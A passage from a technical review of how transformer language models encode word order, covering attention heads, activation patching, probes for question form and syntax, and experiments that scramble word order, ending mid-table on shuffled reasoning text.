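They also left the role of position for future work. If a text names several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, but a match between "first name" and "title" does not identify which title is nearest. The same problem arises with questions. In "they are late but you are ready", a match between "pronoun" and "auxiliary" would make "you" attend to the earlier "are", although "you" begins a statement. The basic method also omits rotation, which changes attention scores in RoPE models but does not appear in the residual stream. Luger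 and colleagues found heads with several unrelated functions in the same model, so a head may have roles other than the one it has in this text.

### Joining two pieces of a word

Once a head attends to the previous token, later parts of the model can combine that token with the current one. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this step by splitting words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token. They measured, two layers before the end, how closely the vector at the last piece matched the model's vector for the whole word. "Poor" split into "po" and "or" scored 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, while "error" split into "err" and "or" scored 0.48.

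The two splits end in the same piece, so any difference at "or" must come from the first piece through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" from the successful split into the failed one. In layer 1, the second layer, this closed 53% of the gap towards the vector for "poor". The model's top next-token prediction also matched its prediction after the whole word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%, while a patch from an unrelated word had almost no effect.

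Three heads carried most of the signal, and almost all of it was in the value vectors at the first piece. Patching the queries, keys or attention patterns made little difference. This makes sense if the heads attend to the first piece in both runs and differ only in what they copy. The experiment shows a limited amount about order, because the patch changes which piece comes first but never puts the same two pieces in the opposite order.

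When Busigin and Pinter instead used pairs that shared the first piece, patching attention closed 1% of the gap, and patching layer 1's feed-forward network closed 53%. Attention brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the current one. The suggested path for questions has the same two steps: a head copies "are" to "you", and a feed-forward network combines them. These results are the closest experimental support for that path, although they concern parts of words.

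The result may not fully apply to separate words. In pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same attention patch closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure, so most of the first word's effect on "cat" must come through other layers. A common phrase like "are you" might behave more like a split word, but Busigin and Pinter did not test one.

Information from an earlier piece of a word takes more layers to reach the last piece when the two are farther apart. For words in two pieces, patching the whole residual stream at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 2. For words in three pieces where only the first differed, this took until layer 5. The pieces in between help pass the information along. By analogy, "are the students ready" might need more layers than "are you ready" because its subject is longer.

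Across twelve models, the depth of this process depended on the position code:

| Position code | Number of models | Layer by which the patch closed 80% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1 to 3 |
| ALiBi, which lowers scores with distance | 1 | 5 |
| Learned vector for each slot | 5 | 5 to 10 |

Two of the models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, have the same tokenizer and training data. GPT-J, which uses RoPE, reached the threshold at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned position vectors, reached it at layer 5. But GPT-J is also several times larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the position code.

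Busigin and Pinter suggest that RoPE lets an early head attend precisely to the previous token, while models with learned position vectors must first compute relative positions over several layers. They have not tested this explanation, but it fits Yedidia's account of GPT-2 small, where a precise previous-token head appears only after several rougher ones.

### Content and position in a bracket-matching head

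Bracket matching is closer to the problem of telling apart two sentences with the same words. The bracket that opened last must close first, so "( [" must be followed by "]" before ")", and "[ (" by ")" before "]". Both openings contain the same tokens, so a model can choose the right closing bracket only if it keeps track of their order.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that early layers of Pythia-1B, an open model with RoPE, write a record of the open brackets and their types into the residual stream. Removing the directions that hold this record from those layers' outputs lowered accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The model therefore uses an internal record that reflects order, although it still makes many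 mistakes.

Head L14H1, near the end of the network, helps to read out the type of bracket that must close. Pythia rotates only 64 of the 256 coordinates in each query and key, so Ji and colleagues could split the head's score into a rotated and an unrotated part. They then measured how often the head's largest attention weight fell on the matching opening bracket:

| Score used | Largest weight on the matching bracket |
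|---|---|
| Full score | 17.57% |
| Unrotated part only | 15.27% |
| Rotated part only | 0.041% |

The head finds the matching bracket in fewer than a fifth of cases, almost entirely through the unrotated part, which cannot respond to distance directly. The rotated part alone almost never succeeds, as expected when the matching bracket may be anywhere from 2 to 24 tokens back.

To test the role of content directly, Ji and colleagues swapped the key at the matching bracket for the key at the same position in another text, where a different type of bracket opened. RoPE rotates both keys by the same angle, so only their content differed. The head's average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063.

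A head that matches content can still depend on order, because content here includes anything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. If an earlier layer has recorded that "you" follows "are", a late head might use that record to recognize "you" without comparing positions itself. The experiments do not show whether Pythia's early layers get order information from rotary embeddings, the causal mask or both.

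### Compensation by other heads

If removing one head changes little, the head may still matter, because other parts of the model can make up for its loss. Yedidia's edit had little effect until the head's output was doubled, and Kamath and colleagues had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads at once. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many. This suggests that heads in later layers had been restoring the lost signal by changing where they attended.

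A different task in GPT-2 small shows how much other heads can compensate for removed ones. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's margin in favour of "Mary" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

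Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the compensating parts are active all along. They reduced a signal in steps and measured the contribution of each later part that receives it. In many parts, the contribution followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma \lambda$$

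Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the signal is gone, and $E_0$ is what the part contributes without the signal. If $\gamma$ is negative, the part works against the signal, and removing the signal also removes that opposition. A part that switched on only after a failure would show a bend in the line. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the law, all with a negative $\gamma$. These results favour steady opposition in those seven heads.

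GPT-2 joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer and then mixes them with one output matrix, so removing a single head means deleting its output before this matrix. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes existing code that deleted part of the result after the mixing, which removed a bit of every head instead of one whole head.

Removing L4H11 alone would therefore be a weak test for the running pair. If GPT-2 still treated "are you ready" as a question, the early previous-token heads might be supplying the same information. A stronger test would remove all seven heads together and hold the attention patterns of the remaining heads fixed.

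## Probes and patching for sentence form and word order

Early heads can record which word came before, and later parts of a model can use that record. A model might also represent the whole sentence as a question or a statement. Researchers have used probes and patching to look for such properties. None of the studies below patches between a yes/no question and a statement with exactly the same words, so each gives only indirect evidence about "are you ready".

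Three abilities are also easy to confuse. A model recognizes question form if it treats "are you ready" as a request for an answer. It produces question form if it puts "are" before "you" when writing a question. The third ability is linking a question word to its gap, as in "who did you see", where "who" links to the gap after "see" that an object would fill in a statement. This linking does not require inversion, since "I know who you saw" has a gap but keeps statement order.

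*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, with a cut-off of July 2025. Only 19% of the articles used interventions, which are methods that change something inside the model.

### What a probe can pick up besides word order

A probe trained on the last token's input vector can separate ordinary questions from ordinary statements with 100% accuracy, before any attention has taken place. This is because questions end in "?" and statements in ".", and the residual stream at each token starts with that token's own vector.

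A probe that reads an earlier token may still pick up punctuation or capitalization rather than word order. In an encoder, the question mark can affect every token's vector. Even in a decoder, a head can copy information from a capitalized "Are" at the start of the sentence. An average over all tokens includes both cues.

A common control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If the probe still scores well, it is memorizing sentences. But this control can't distinguish a probe that relies only on the question mark from one that uses a more interesting feature, such as word order, because both would score 100% with the real labels and about 50% with shuffled ones.

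Another control subtracts from each vector the average of all vectors for the same token. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) used it to keep probes from relying on token identity. It would remove too much from ordinary questions and statements. If every "?" belongs to a question, the average for "?" is also the average for questions, so subtracting it leaves both classes with an average of zero. A probe that compares averages would then find no difference, even if the model represented question form perfectly.

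A better control uses two sentences with the same tokens, as in the lower-case, unpunctuated version of the running pair. A classifier that only counts words must then give both sentences the same label, so it scores exactly 50%. A probe on the input vector at "ready" also scores 50%. If a probe at "ready" does better in a later layer, it must be using information about word order.

Even then, the probe might have learned a few word pairs. Researchers could check this by testing it on auxiliaries absent from the training data and on inverted statements such as "rarely are you ready".

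### Question types in seven languages

Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, trained probes to separate yes/no questions from wh-questions using the representations of Glot500-m, a 12-layer encoder that covers 511 languages. They used 8,620 questions in seven languages, about half of each type. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of all tokens in a question and trained a small neural network on these averages.

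For comparison, they trained classifiers on TF-IDF features, which record how often each token occurs, give more weight to rarer tokens and ignore word order. The table shows the accuracy of the better of two such classifiers, the best probe, and a version of Glot500-m that they trained further on the task. Chance is about 50%.

| Language | Token counts | Best probe | Layer of best probe | Further-trained model |
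|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 97.4% | 85.7% | 2 | 74.1% |
| English | 83.6% | 97.3% | 5 | 91.8% |
| Finnish | 87.2% | 94.5% | 5 | 92.3% |
| Indonesian | 67.3% | 80.9% | 6 | 73.6% |
| Japanese | 64.1% | 82.6% | 10 | 88.0% |
| Korean | 73.6% | 76.4% | 9 | 91.1% |
| Russian | 86.4% | 97.3% | 11 | 96.4% |

Token counts identify questions best in Arabic, which has an unambiguous particle for yes/no questions. In English, the probe does almost 14 points better than token counts. Kokot and Poelman suggest that a model needs context to identify changes in form such as inversion.

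That explanation is doubtful for English, because "did she leave" and "when did she leave" are both inverted and differ only in the wh-word. The probe may do better because Glot500-m has already learned that "when" and "where" are similar, while a classifier based on counts has to learn about each word from the training questions.

Memorization is unlikely to explain the English probe's accuracy, which was 95% higher in relative terms than its shuffled-label controls' accuracy. That puts the controls at about 50%. But the dataset contains no statements, so the results do not show whether Glot500-m represents the difference between a question and a statement.

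### Rhetorical questions

A rhetorical question has the form of a question but does not ask for information. "Who would ever agree with this?" is usually a criticism. Probes that separate rhetorical questions from sincere ones therefore test how a model represents the purpose of a question more than its form.

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones in two decoders, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. One dataset had 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the tweet before it, and the other had 971 questions from Reddit. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random rhetorical question higher than a random sincere one, which is 0.5 by chance. Using the vector at the last token, the probes reached about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter data and 0.8 to 0.85 on the Reddit data.

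In the main check, Yao and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other. AUROC was still about 0.7 to 0.8, but the two probes had not found the same internal feature. The directions they learned had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4. Yao and colleagues also compared the fifth of the questions that each probe ranked as most rhetorical. Often, less than 20% of the questions on at least one list were on both. Two random lists of that size would give about 11%.

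The probes seem to have picked up different cues. In Qwen3-32B, the direction from the Reddit data highly ranked long arguments built around rhetorical questions. The direction from the Twitter data highly ranked short interrogative phrases, and its second-ranked example was a sincere request for clarification. A probe for question form could have the same problem, because a high score on new data would not show whether the probe had detected inversion, a question mark or a typical question topic.

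Yao and colleagues also ran a small intervention. They gave Qwen3-32B a tweet, asked it to write one follow-up question, and added a multiple of the rhetorical direction to its residual stream. GPT-5.1 rated the questions from 1 (purely informational) to 10 (strongly rhetorical). At the larger multiples, the average rating reached about 7 at several layers. The direction therefore affects what Qwen3-32B writes, although they don't describe a comparison with a random direction. Because the model always had to write a question, the test doesn't show how it chooses between a question and a statement.

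### Grammaticality

Li and Kim probed 25 decoders, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, for whether a sentence is grammatical. Their probe has very little capacity to learn anything by itself. It takes the average vector of the grammatical sentences, $\mu_1$, and of the ungrammatical ones, $\mu_0$, and classifies a new vector $x$ by the sign of

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^T x$$

after the subtraction of each token's average. They built this probe from examples in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs. A probe counted as successful on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than probes with shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. Success rates ranged from 13.4% of the datasets for the smallest model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

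Even in the five models with the strongest results, successful probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy on English. The signal is widespread but weak, at least for a probe this simple.

Forty of the datasets mark the word at which one sentence becomes ungrammatical. Probes detected the problem at that word but found no signal beyond noise at the token before it. This fits a decoder's access to only the current and earlier tokens.

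Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, so the probes might have measured probability rather than grammaticality. To test this, Li and Kim built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model. Other tests showed that the probes overlapped somewhat with properties such as plausibility, but removing the shared directions hardly affected the probes.

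Both "are you ready" and "you are ready" are grammatical, so a grammaticality probe should give them the same label. Researchers could still use the probe to test the use of word order by putting the pair in a longer sentence. "I wonder whether you are ready" is grammatical, but "I wonder whether are you ready", with the same words, is not. Li and Kim did not intervene on the models, so their results do not show that the models use this direction when they predict text.

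### Subjects and objects

Word order in English also shows who did what to whom. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters* (2022), Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald trained probes to separate subjects from objects in BERT and GPT-2. In "the chef chopped the onion", a probe can predict the roles from the words alone, because the chef is more likely to do the chopping. They also tested sentences with the roles swapped, such as "the onion chopped the chef". Early layers mostly reflected each word's usual role, but in later layers word order was crucial for words in unusual roles.

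Those results came from probes. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, added an intervention on roles, using OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They proposed that models combine each word with its role. If $f$ is a vector for a word and $r$ a vector for a role, the sentence vector is approximately a linear function of

$$f_{\text{linguist}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}} + f_{\text{see}} \otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{student}} \otimes r_{\text{object}}$$

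where $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. A plain sum of word vectors would be the same for "the linguist will see the student" and "the student will see the linguist". With roles included, the two sums differ by

$$(f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{student}}) \otimes (r_{\text{subject}} - r_{\text{object}})$$

which is zero only if the words or the roles have identical vectors. The same idea would separate "you are" from "are you" if the roles were slots in the sentence.

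This formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the language models' vectors at the full stop. Ordinary linear probes could also identify the subject and object from those vectors with high accuracy. The same 77 occupations could fill either role, so the words alone were not enough to tell the subject from the object.

For the intervention, Zhang and McCoy used active sentences followed by unfinished passive ones, such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". The model should continue with "linguist". They replaced "linguist" with "actor" in a second prompt and patched vectors between the two runs. Patches at the subject had the most effect on the answer in early layers, while patches at the final token had the most effect in later layers. Patches computed from the formula gave almost the same results as ordinary ones.

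The experiment shows that the noun's identity moves to the end of the text, where the model uses it. It is weaker evidence about roles, because the correct noun is the only one that the passive sentence doesn't repeat. A model could choose it without tracking which noun was the subject. The prompts also differ in one word, not in word order. Patching between "the linguist will see the student" and "the student will see the linguist" would test order more directly.

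Even a clear result about roles would not explain how the model distinguishes "you are ready" from "are you ready". "You" is the subject of both, so the inversion changes the sentence type but not the roles.

### Heads that carry word order in translation

Translating "green car" from English into French changes the word order, because French puts "verte" after "voiture". Dutch keeps the English order. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses this difference to study word order in three multilingual decoders (Llama 3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and mGPT).

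In one example, the model has to translate "I saw the green car" into French and has already written "J'ai vu la". The next word should be the noun "voiture". In a second prompt, it has to translate "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the next word should be the adjective "rode". The researchers patched one layer at a time from the Dutch run into the French run. The two prompts differ in word order, language and content, so the next word shows which of the three the patch carried over.

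In Llama 3, "voiture" remained the top prediction when patching before layer 14. From layer 14, the top prediction was "verte", which is still French and describes the green car, but follows Dutch word order. From layer 17 it was the Dutch "groene", and from layer 19 it was "rode" ("red"). The model seems to determine word order before language or content.

The average effects for noun phrases are less striking. The table gives the largest increase in the probability of each kind of word, with the layer in brackets:

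| Model | New order only | New order and language | New order, language and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.02 (7) | 0.12 (12) | 0.23 (19) |
| Aya Expanse | 0.10 (11) | 0.52 (19) | 0.65 (31) |
| Llama 3 | 0.09 (14) | 0.21 (16) | 0.55 (25) |

The study also covers the order of verbs and objects and the position of modal verbs. The effect of order peaked first in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In two of those eight, both in mGPT, the effect of order alone rounds to 0.00, so the layer where it peaks means little.

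The researchers then patched individual heads. In Llama 3, head 25 had by far the strongest effect on word order of any head in layer 14, as did head 0 in layer 15 of Aya Expanse. In mGPT, the effect was spread over several heads, and the strongest of them also affected language.

To separate order from language, one experiment replaced the head's output in one translation with its average output for another target language. In a translation into French, substituting the average for Vietnamese, which also puts the noun before the adjective, should change little. Substituting the average for German should shift the prediction towards an adjective. The results mostly followed this pattern, and the German average did not make German words more likely. The effects were small, weaker in Aya Expanse, and absent in two of the models when the original target language was German.

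These heads help determine what kind of word a model writes next, so the evidence does not show how the model processes the order of words already in the text. A comparable test for questions would prompt a model to turn "you are ready" into a question and look for heads that make it begin with "are". The study did not include such a test. The heads that determine whether a noun or an adjective comes next may not be the ones that determine whether a subject or an auxiliary does.

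### A shared direction for wh-words and gaps

More studies have intervened on wh-questions, but they mostly test the link between the wh-word and its gap. "I know who the man liked" can end there because "who" is the object of "liked", but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him" after it. Linguists call the displaced word a filler and its link to the gap a filler-gap dependency. These dependencies also occur in relative clauses and in sentences such as "the boy, the man liked".

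Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, asked whether models handle seven such constructions in the same way. They used distributed alignment search, a form of patching that changes a vector along only one direction. Let $b$ be the vector from the sentence without a filler, $s$ the vector from the sentence with one, and $a$ a direction of length 1. The patched vector is

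$$b' = b + \big((s - b) \cdot a\big)\, a$$

The part of $b$ along $a$ now matches that of $s$, and everything perpendicular to $a$ stays the same. Training adjusts $a$, while the model stays frozen, until the model continues the patched sentence as it would the other one. Here, the model should end the sentence after "I know that the man liked".

To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities of the two continuations before the patch ($P$) and after it ($P'$):

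$$\ln \frac{P(\text{him})}{P(\text{full stop})} + \ln \frac{P'(\text{full stop})}{P'(\text{him})}$$

A patch with no effect scores 0. If the probabilities were 0.8 for "him" and 0.1 for the full stop, and the patch swapped them, the score would be $2 \ln 8$, or about 4.2.

Boguraev and colleagues ran the search on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and found similar results in all three. In one experiment, they learned a direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh. In single-clause sentences, the effects were significantly larger at every position than on two control tasks. One control was subject-verb agreement, and the other contrasted verbs such as "ran", which can end a sentence, with verbs such as "liked", which need an object. The verb control had the same two continuations as many of the test sentences, so a direction that only made punctuation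 more likely should have worked there too.

The direction transferred better when both constructions were about people or both about things, and it transferred weakly between one clause and the next. Transfer also tended to be stronger from frequent constructions to rare ones than from rare to frequent.

For main-clause questions, the pair was "who did the man like", followed by a question mark, and "did the man like", followed by "him". Both are inverted, and the second begins a yes/no question, so the patch changes the kind of question without changing the inversion.

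Directions transferred better between two constructions at several positions when both were inverted or neither was. But only the main-clause questions in these sentences are inverted, so anything else that sets them apart, such as the added "did", could have produced the same result.

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated the search on a much smaller model with GPT-2's architecture, trained on up to about 100 million words of text chosen to resemble a child's experience of language. The effects were weak after 10 million tokens and strong only after about 50 million. They also found transfer between wh-questions and sentences such as "the book, the author read", though it was weaker than transfer within either construction. They caution that punctuation may have influenced their results.

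### Individual heads in Pythia

A learned direction can overfit its training sentences. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested this on sentences with new words and templates. Directions from distributed alignment search failed to generalize to the new sentences. Ordinary activation patching, which requires no training, gave consistent results on both the training sentences and the new ones.

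Ordinary patching showed that the same few heads mattered in all seven constructions. In Pythia 1B, the most important were heads 5 and 6 of layer 7 and head 2 of layer 9. These heads bring information about the filler to the verb, where the model predicts whether an object follows. They also mattered in 20 sentences from real text. The evidence for a shared mechanism therefore doesn't rest only on the learned directions, which may be partly tied to particular words.

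Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the activity of the three heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on sentences with fillers and gaps rose or stayed the same. It also rose on some tests of subject-verb agreement, but only where other nouns stood between the subject and the verb. The heads may therefore link distant words in general, so it is unclear whether they help detect "are you", where the words are adjacent and a previous-token head could be enough.

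### Patching between a question and a near-matching statement

One pair of prompts in the same study comes close to a direct comparison of questions and statements. English allows "any" in questions such as "has the actor sold any", while a plain statement normally takes "some". Kumon and Yanaka patched between "has the actor sold" and "the actor sold" and measured the change in the probability of "any". If a patch makes "any" more likely after the statement, it has carried over something the model associates with the question.

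The patch might have carried over only the word "has", which the statement lacks. A head that found "has" anywhere in the sentence could produce the effect without responding to word order. This pair was one of eight contexts for "any", along with negation and "if" clauses, and the reported results combine all eight. Unlike the wh-constructions, the eight did not share a single mechanism.

The question "has the actor sold" and the statement "the actor has sold" contain the same four words, and "sold" comes fourth in both. Patching the vector at "sold" from one into the other could show the layer at which information about word order reaches that position, and patching single heads could show which heads carry it there.

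The running pair allows an even simpler measure, because a model that represents "are you ready" as a question should assign "?" a higher probability than "." after it. Patching the whole vector at "ready" in the last layer would trivially transfer this difference, since the model computes its prediction from that vector. It would be more informative to find the earliest layer at which the patch works and the heads that are enough to produce the same change.

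## Tests with scrambled word order

To measure how much models rely on word order, many researchers have scrambled the words of a text, either in training or when testing a finished model, and recorded how much performance falls. In 2021 the losses looked so small that models seemed to barely need word order. Later studies explained part of that result and found tasks on which scrambling greatly reduces performance.

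### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, an encoder closely related to BERT, on books and Wikipedia. For one version, they shuffled every sentence so that no word kept its place. They trained another on normal text but gave it no position codes. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a particular task) using sentences in normal order.

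On the tasks scored by accuracy, the shuffled model averaged only 3.3 points below the normal one. In one of these tasks, PAWS, the model judges whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, which should require information about word order. The shuffled model scored 89.7% on it, against 94.5% for the normal model and 57.2% for the one without position codes. Sinha and colleagues concluded that such models succeed mostly by learning which words occur together.

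The shuffled model could still have learned about order during fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too, accuracy fell only slightly on two tasks but noticeably on most others, including PAWS. Tests without fine-tuning also showed much larger gaps:

| Test | Normal model | Shuffled model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 81.8% | 58.4% |
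| Singular or plural verb, with another noun between subject and verb | 91.2% | 59.0% |
| Grammatical minimal pairs | 88.1% | 70.7% |

Chance is about 50% in each row. On a fourth test, which replaced the key words with random ones, the two models scored almost the same, about 68%.

The test in the first row is the closest to the running pair, because "you are" and "are you" also differ by a swap of two adjacent words. But most swaps in that test produce bad English, so a model can pass by detecting the error. That wouldn't work for the running pair, because both versions are good English.

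### How order leaked into the shuffled models

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) examined the same models before fine-tuning by training a probe to judge which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the probe reached 80.4% accuracy on the normal model, 71.8% on the shuffled one and 50.2% on the one without position codes.

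Some order survived the shuffling because Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them into pieces. If the tokenizer splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens", the two pieces stay together and in order wherever the word lands. A model can therefore learn from shuffled text to attend to the previous token.

Shuffling a short sentence can also leave some neighbouring words together by chance. If every word must move, "are you ready" can become only "you ready are" or "ready are you", and the second still contains "are you". Likewise, "you are ready" can become only "are ready you" or "ready you are", and the second still contains "you are". In three-word sentences like these, each pair would appear only in shuffles of the sentence that originally contained it.

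Abdou and colleagues then trained small models on text shuffled after it had been split into tokens, and the models' position vectors still had some structure. They attributed this to sentence length. Some words are more common in short sentences, and a token in a late position must belong to a long one, so a token's position helps predict which word it is. To test this, they replaced the training text with tokens drawn at random. The structure disappeared when all sentences drew on the same word frequencies, and returned when short and long sentences had different ones.

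The shuffled models had used these leaks. For each head, Abdou and colleagues recorded the distance from a token to the token it attended to most. Heads in the shuffled model favoured neighbouring tokens, even in the first layer, while the distances were more evenly spread in the model without position codes. This measure uses only the largest weight, so it cannot show how sharply the heads attended to neighbours.

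The results also depended on the benchmark. On two harder language-understanding tasks, the shuffled model lost an average of 1.75 points. On six others it lost 8.1, and the model without position codes lost 19.8. One of the six requires working out what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Either man could have done the explaining, so only word order shows who did. Accuracy on this task fell from 73.5% to 62.9%. Fine-tuning on normal text evidently did not make up for what the model missed in pretraining.

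### Moving a sentence to later slots

A model may also depend on where a sentence starts, even when its words stay in order. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) tested models that have a vector for each position. They gave the words of a sentence the vectors for positions 101, 102 and so on, which kept the distances between the words the same. Only special starting tokens came before the sentence.

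When sentences were shifted from the normal starting position, accuracy on the minimal pairs in BLiMP fell sharply in every model tested except RoBERTa, and decoders had the largest drops. In GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity at the normal starting position. Decoders from Meta's OPT family also gave erratic results on six other tasks. The larger models, up to 30 billion parameters, seemed more sensitive to the shift.

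These models had not learned to treat a sentence the same way in every slot. But the test is unnatural, because in training a word in slot 101 normally had about a hundred tokens before it. The losses may partly reflect this unfamiliar setup, so they do not show that GPT-2 fails to distinguish "are you" from "you are" in the middle of an ordinary document. The method does not apply to position codes based on relative distance, such as RoPE, because the shift would not affect them.

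### Graded scrambling in five languages

Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, scrambled text only at test time. They hid one content word in each sentence, rearranged the sentence and asked two multilingual encoders to restore the word. The table shows how often one of them, XLM-R, produced exactly the right word:

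| Language | Normal order | Content words shuffled | Heads and dependents swapped | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 33.8% | 19.5% | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| English | 30.3% | 16.6% | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Spanish | 33.8% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 1.3% |
| Russian | 29.3% | 14.7% | 7.8% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 2.5% |

In the fourth column, "head" means a word that governs others grammatically. For example, a verb might change places with its subject. Across both models and all five languages, shuffling every word removed between 91% and 98% of the original accuracy. Russian did no better than English, although Russian case endings show who did what to whom in almost any word order.

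Swapping heads and dependents hurt performance on English more than shuffling content words did, but it also moved 46% of the words, compared with 16% for the shuffle. The larger effect therefore may not mean that the order of verbs and their subjects and objects is especially important. Feldman and colleagues add that scrambling makes sentences malformed as well as disordered, so a model may fail partly because the text is unlike anything it was trained on.

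These large drops are compatible with the small ones from 2021, because the earlier models had trained on shuffled text and many of their tasks needed only a general idea of what a sentence was about. Restoring an exact word depends much more on the neighbouring words.

### Languages with flexible word order

If a language allows many word orders, position might matter less for a model trained on it. Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* by training three encoders for each of seven languages, one with absolute position codes, one with relative codes and one with none.

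The effect of removing position codes depended more on the task than on the language. Models without codes sorted sentences by topic almost as accurately as models with them, but were far worse at working out which words depend on which. Even in Basque, whose word order is very flexible, they scored 40 points lower on this second task than models with relative codes. In most of the languages, a probe for swapped neighbouring words did no better than chance on the models without codes. This is expected, since an unmasked encoder without codes provably cannot register order. Tatariya and colleagues caution that their training settings may have favoured the models with codes.

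Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, asked how hard scrambled languages are to learn. They trained small decoders from scratch on versions of ten European languages, after removing capitals and punctuation. For each sentence length they drew one rearrangement $\pi$ and applied it to every sentence of that length. Its probability was

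$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\pi)}}{Z}$$

where $d(\pi)$ is the number of swaps of neighbours needed to restore the original order and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large positive $\theta$ preserves the order, zero makes all orders equally likely, and a large negative value reverses the sentence. For three words and $\theta = 1$, the original order has a probability of 0.49. The order that turns "you are ready" into "are you ready" has a probability of 0.18.

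Surprisal, which measures how improbable each next token is under a model's predictions, rose as the order became less regular and peaked near $\theta = 0$. Reversed text was almost as easy to learn as normal text. The difference in surprisal between them was about 6% of the rise caused by fully irregular order.

This pattern suggests that the models need consistent order among nearby words. Reversing "are you ready" and "you are ready" gives "ready you are" and "ready are you", so the auxiliary and the subject stay adjacent and their order still distinguishes the two sentences. The irregular versions also preserve the difference, because all three-word sentences are rearranged in the same way. But the rule changes with sentence length, and a left-to-right decoder has to process the words before the sentence's length is available to it.

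Languages with flexible word order were no more robust as a group than those with fixed order ($p = 0.55$). Simple statistics, such as the share of the text made up of the most common words, predicted the differences between languages much better.

Earlier experiments with GPT-2 on English gave a similar ranking. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) found that sentences shuffled at random were the hardest to learn. Next came sentences shuffled by a fixed rule for each length, then sentences shuffled within small windows. Reversed text was almost as easy to learn as normal text. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the comparison to more languages. GPT-2 tended to learn real languages better than altered ones, but some altered versions were easier to learn than some real languages.

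### Reasoning text in the wrong order

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled this text and gave it back to the model that had written it, along with an opening phrase that forced an immediate answer. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics and on programming problems:

| Shuffled units | OLMo, maths | GPT-OSS, maths | DeepSeek, maths | OLMo, code | GPT-OSS, code | DeepSeek, code |
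|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% | 55.9% | 50.3% | 63.5% |
| Lines | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% | 46.3% | 43.4% | 61.0% |
| Words | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% | 0.3% | 31.1% | 27.2% |
| Tokens | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 20.8% |

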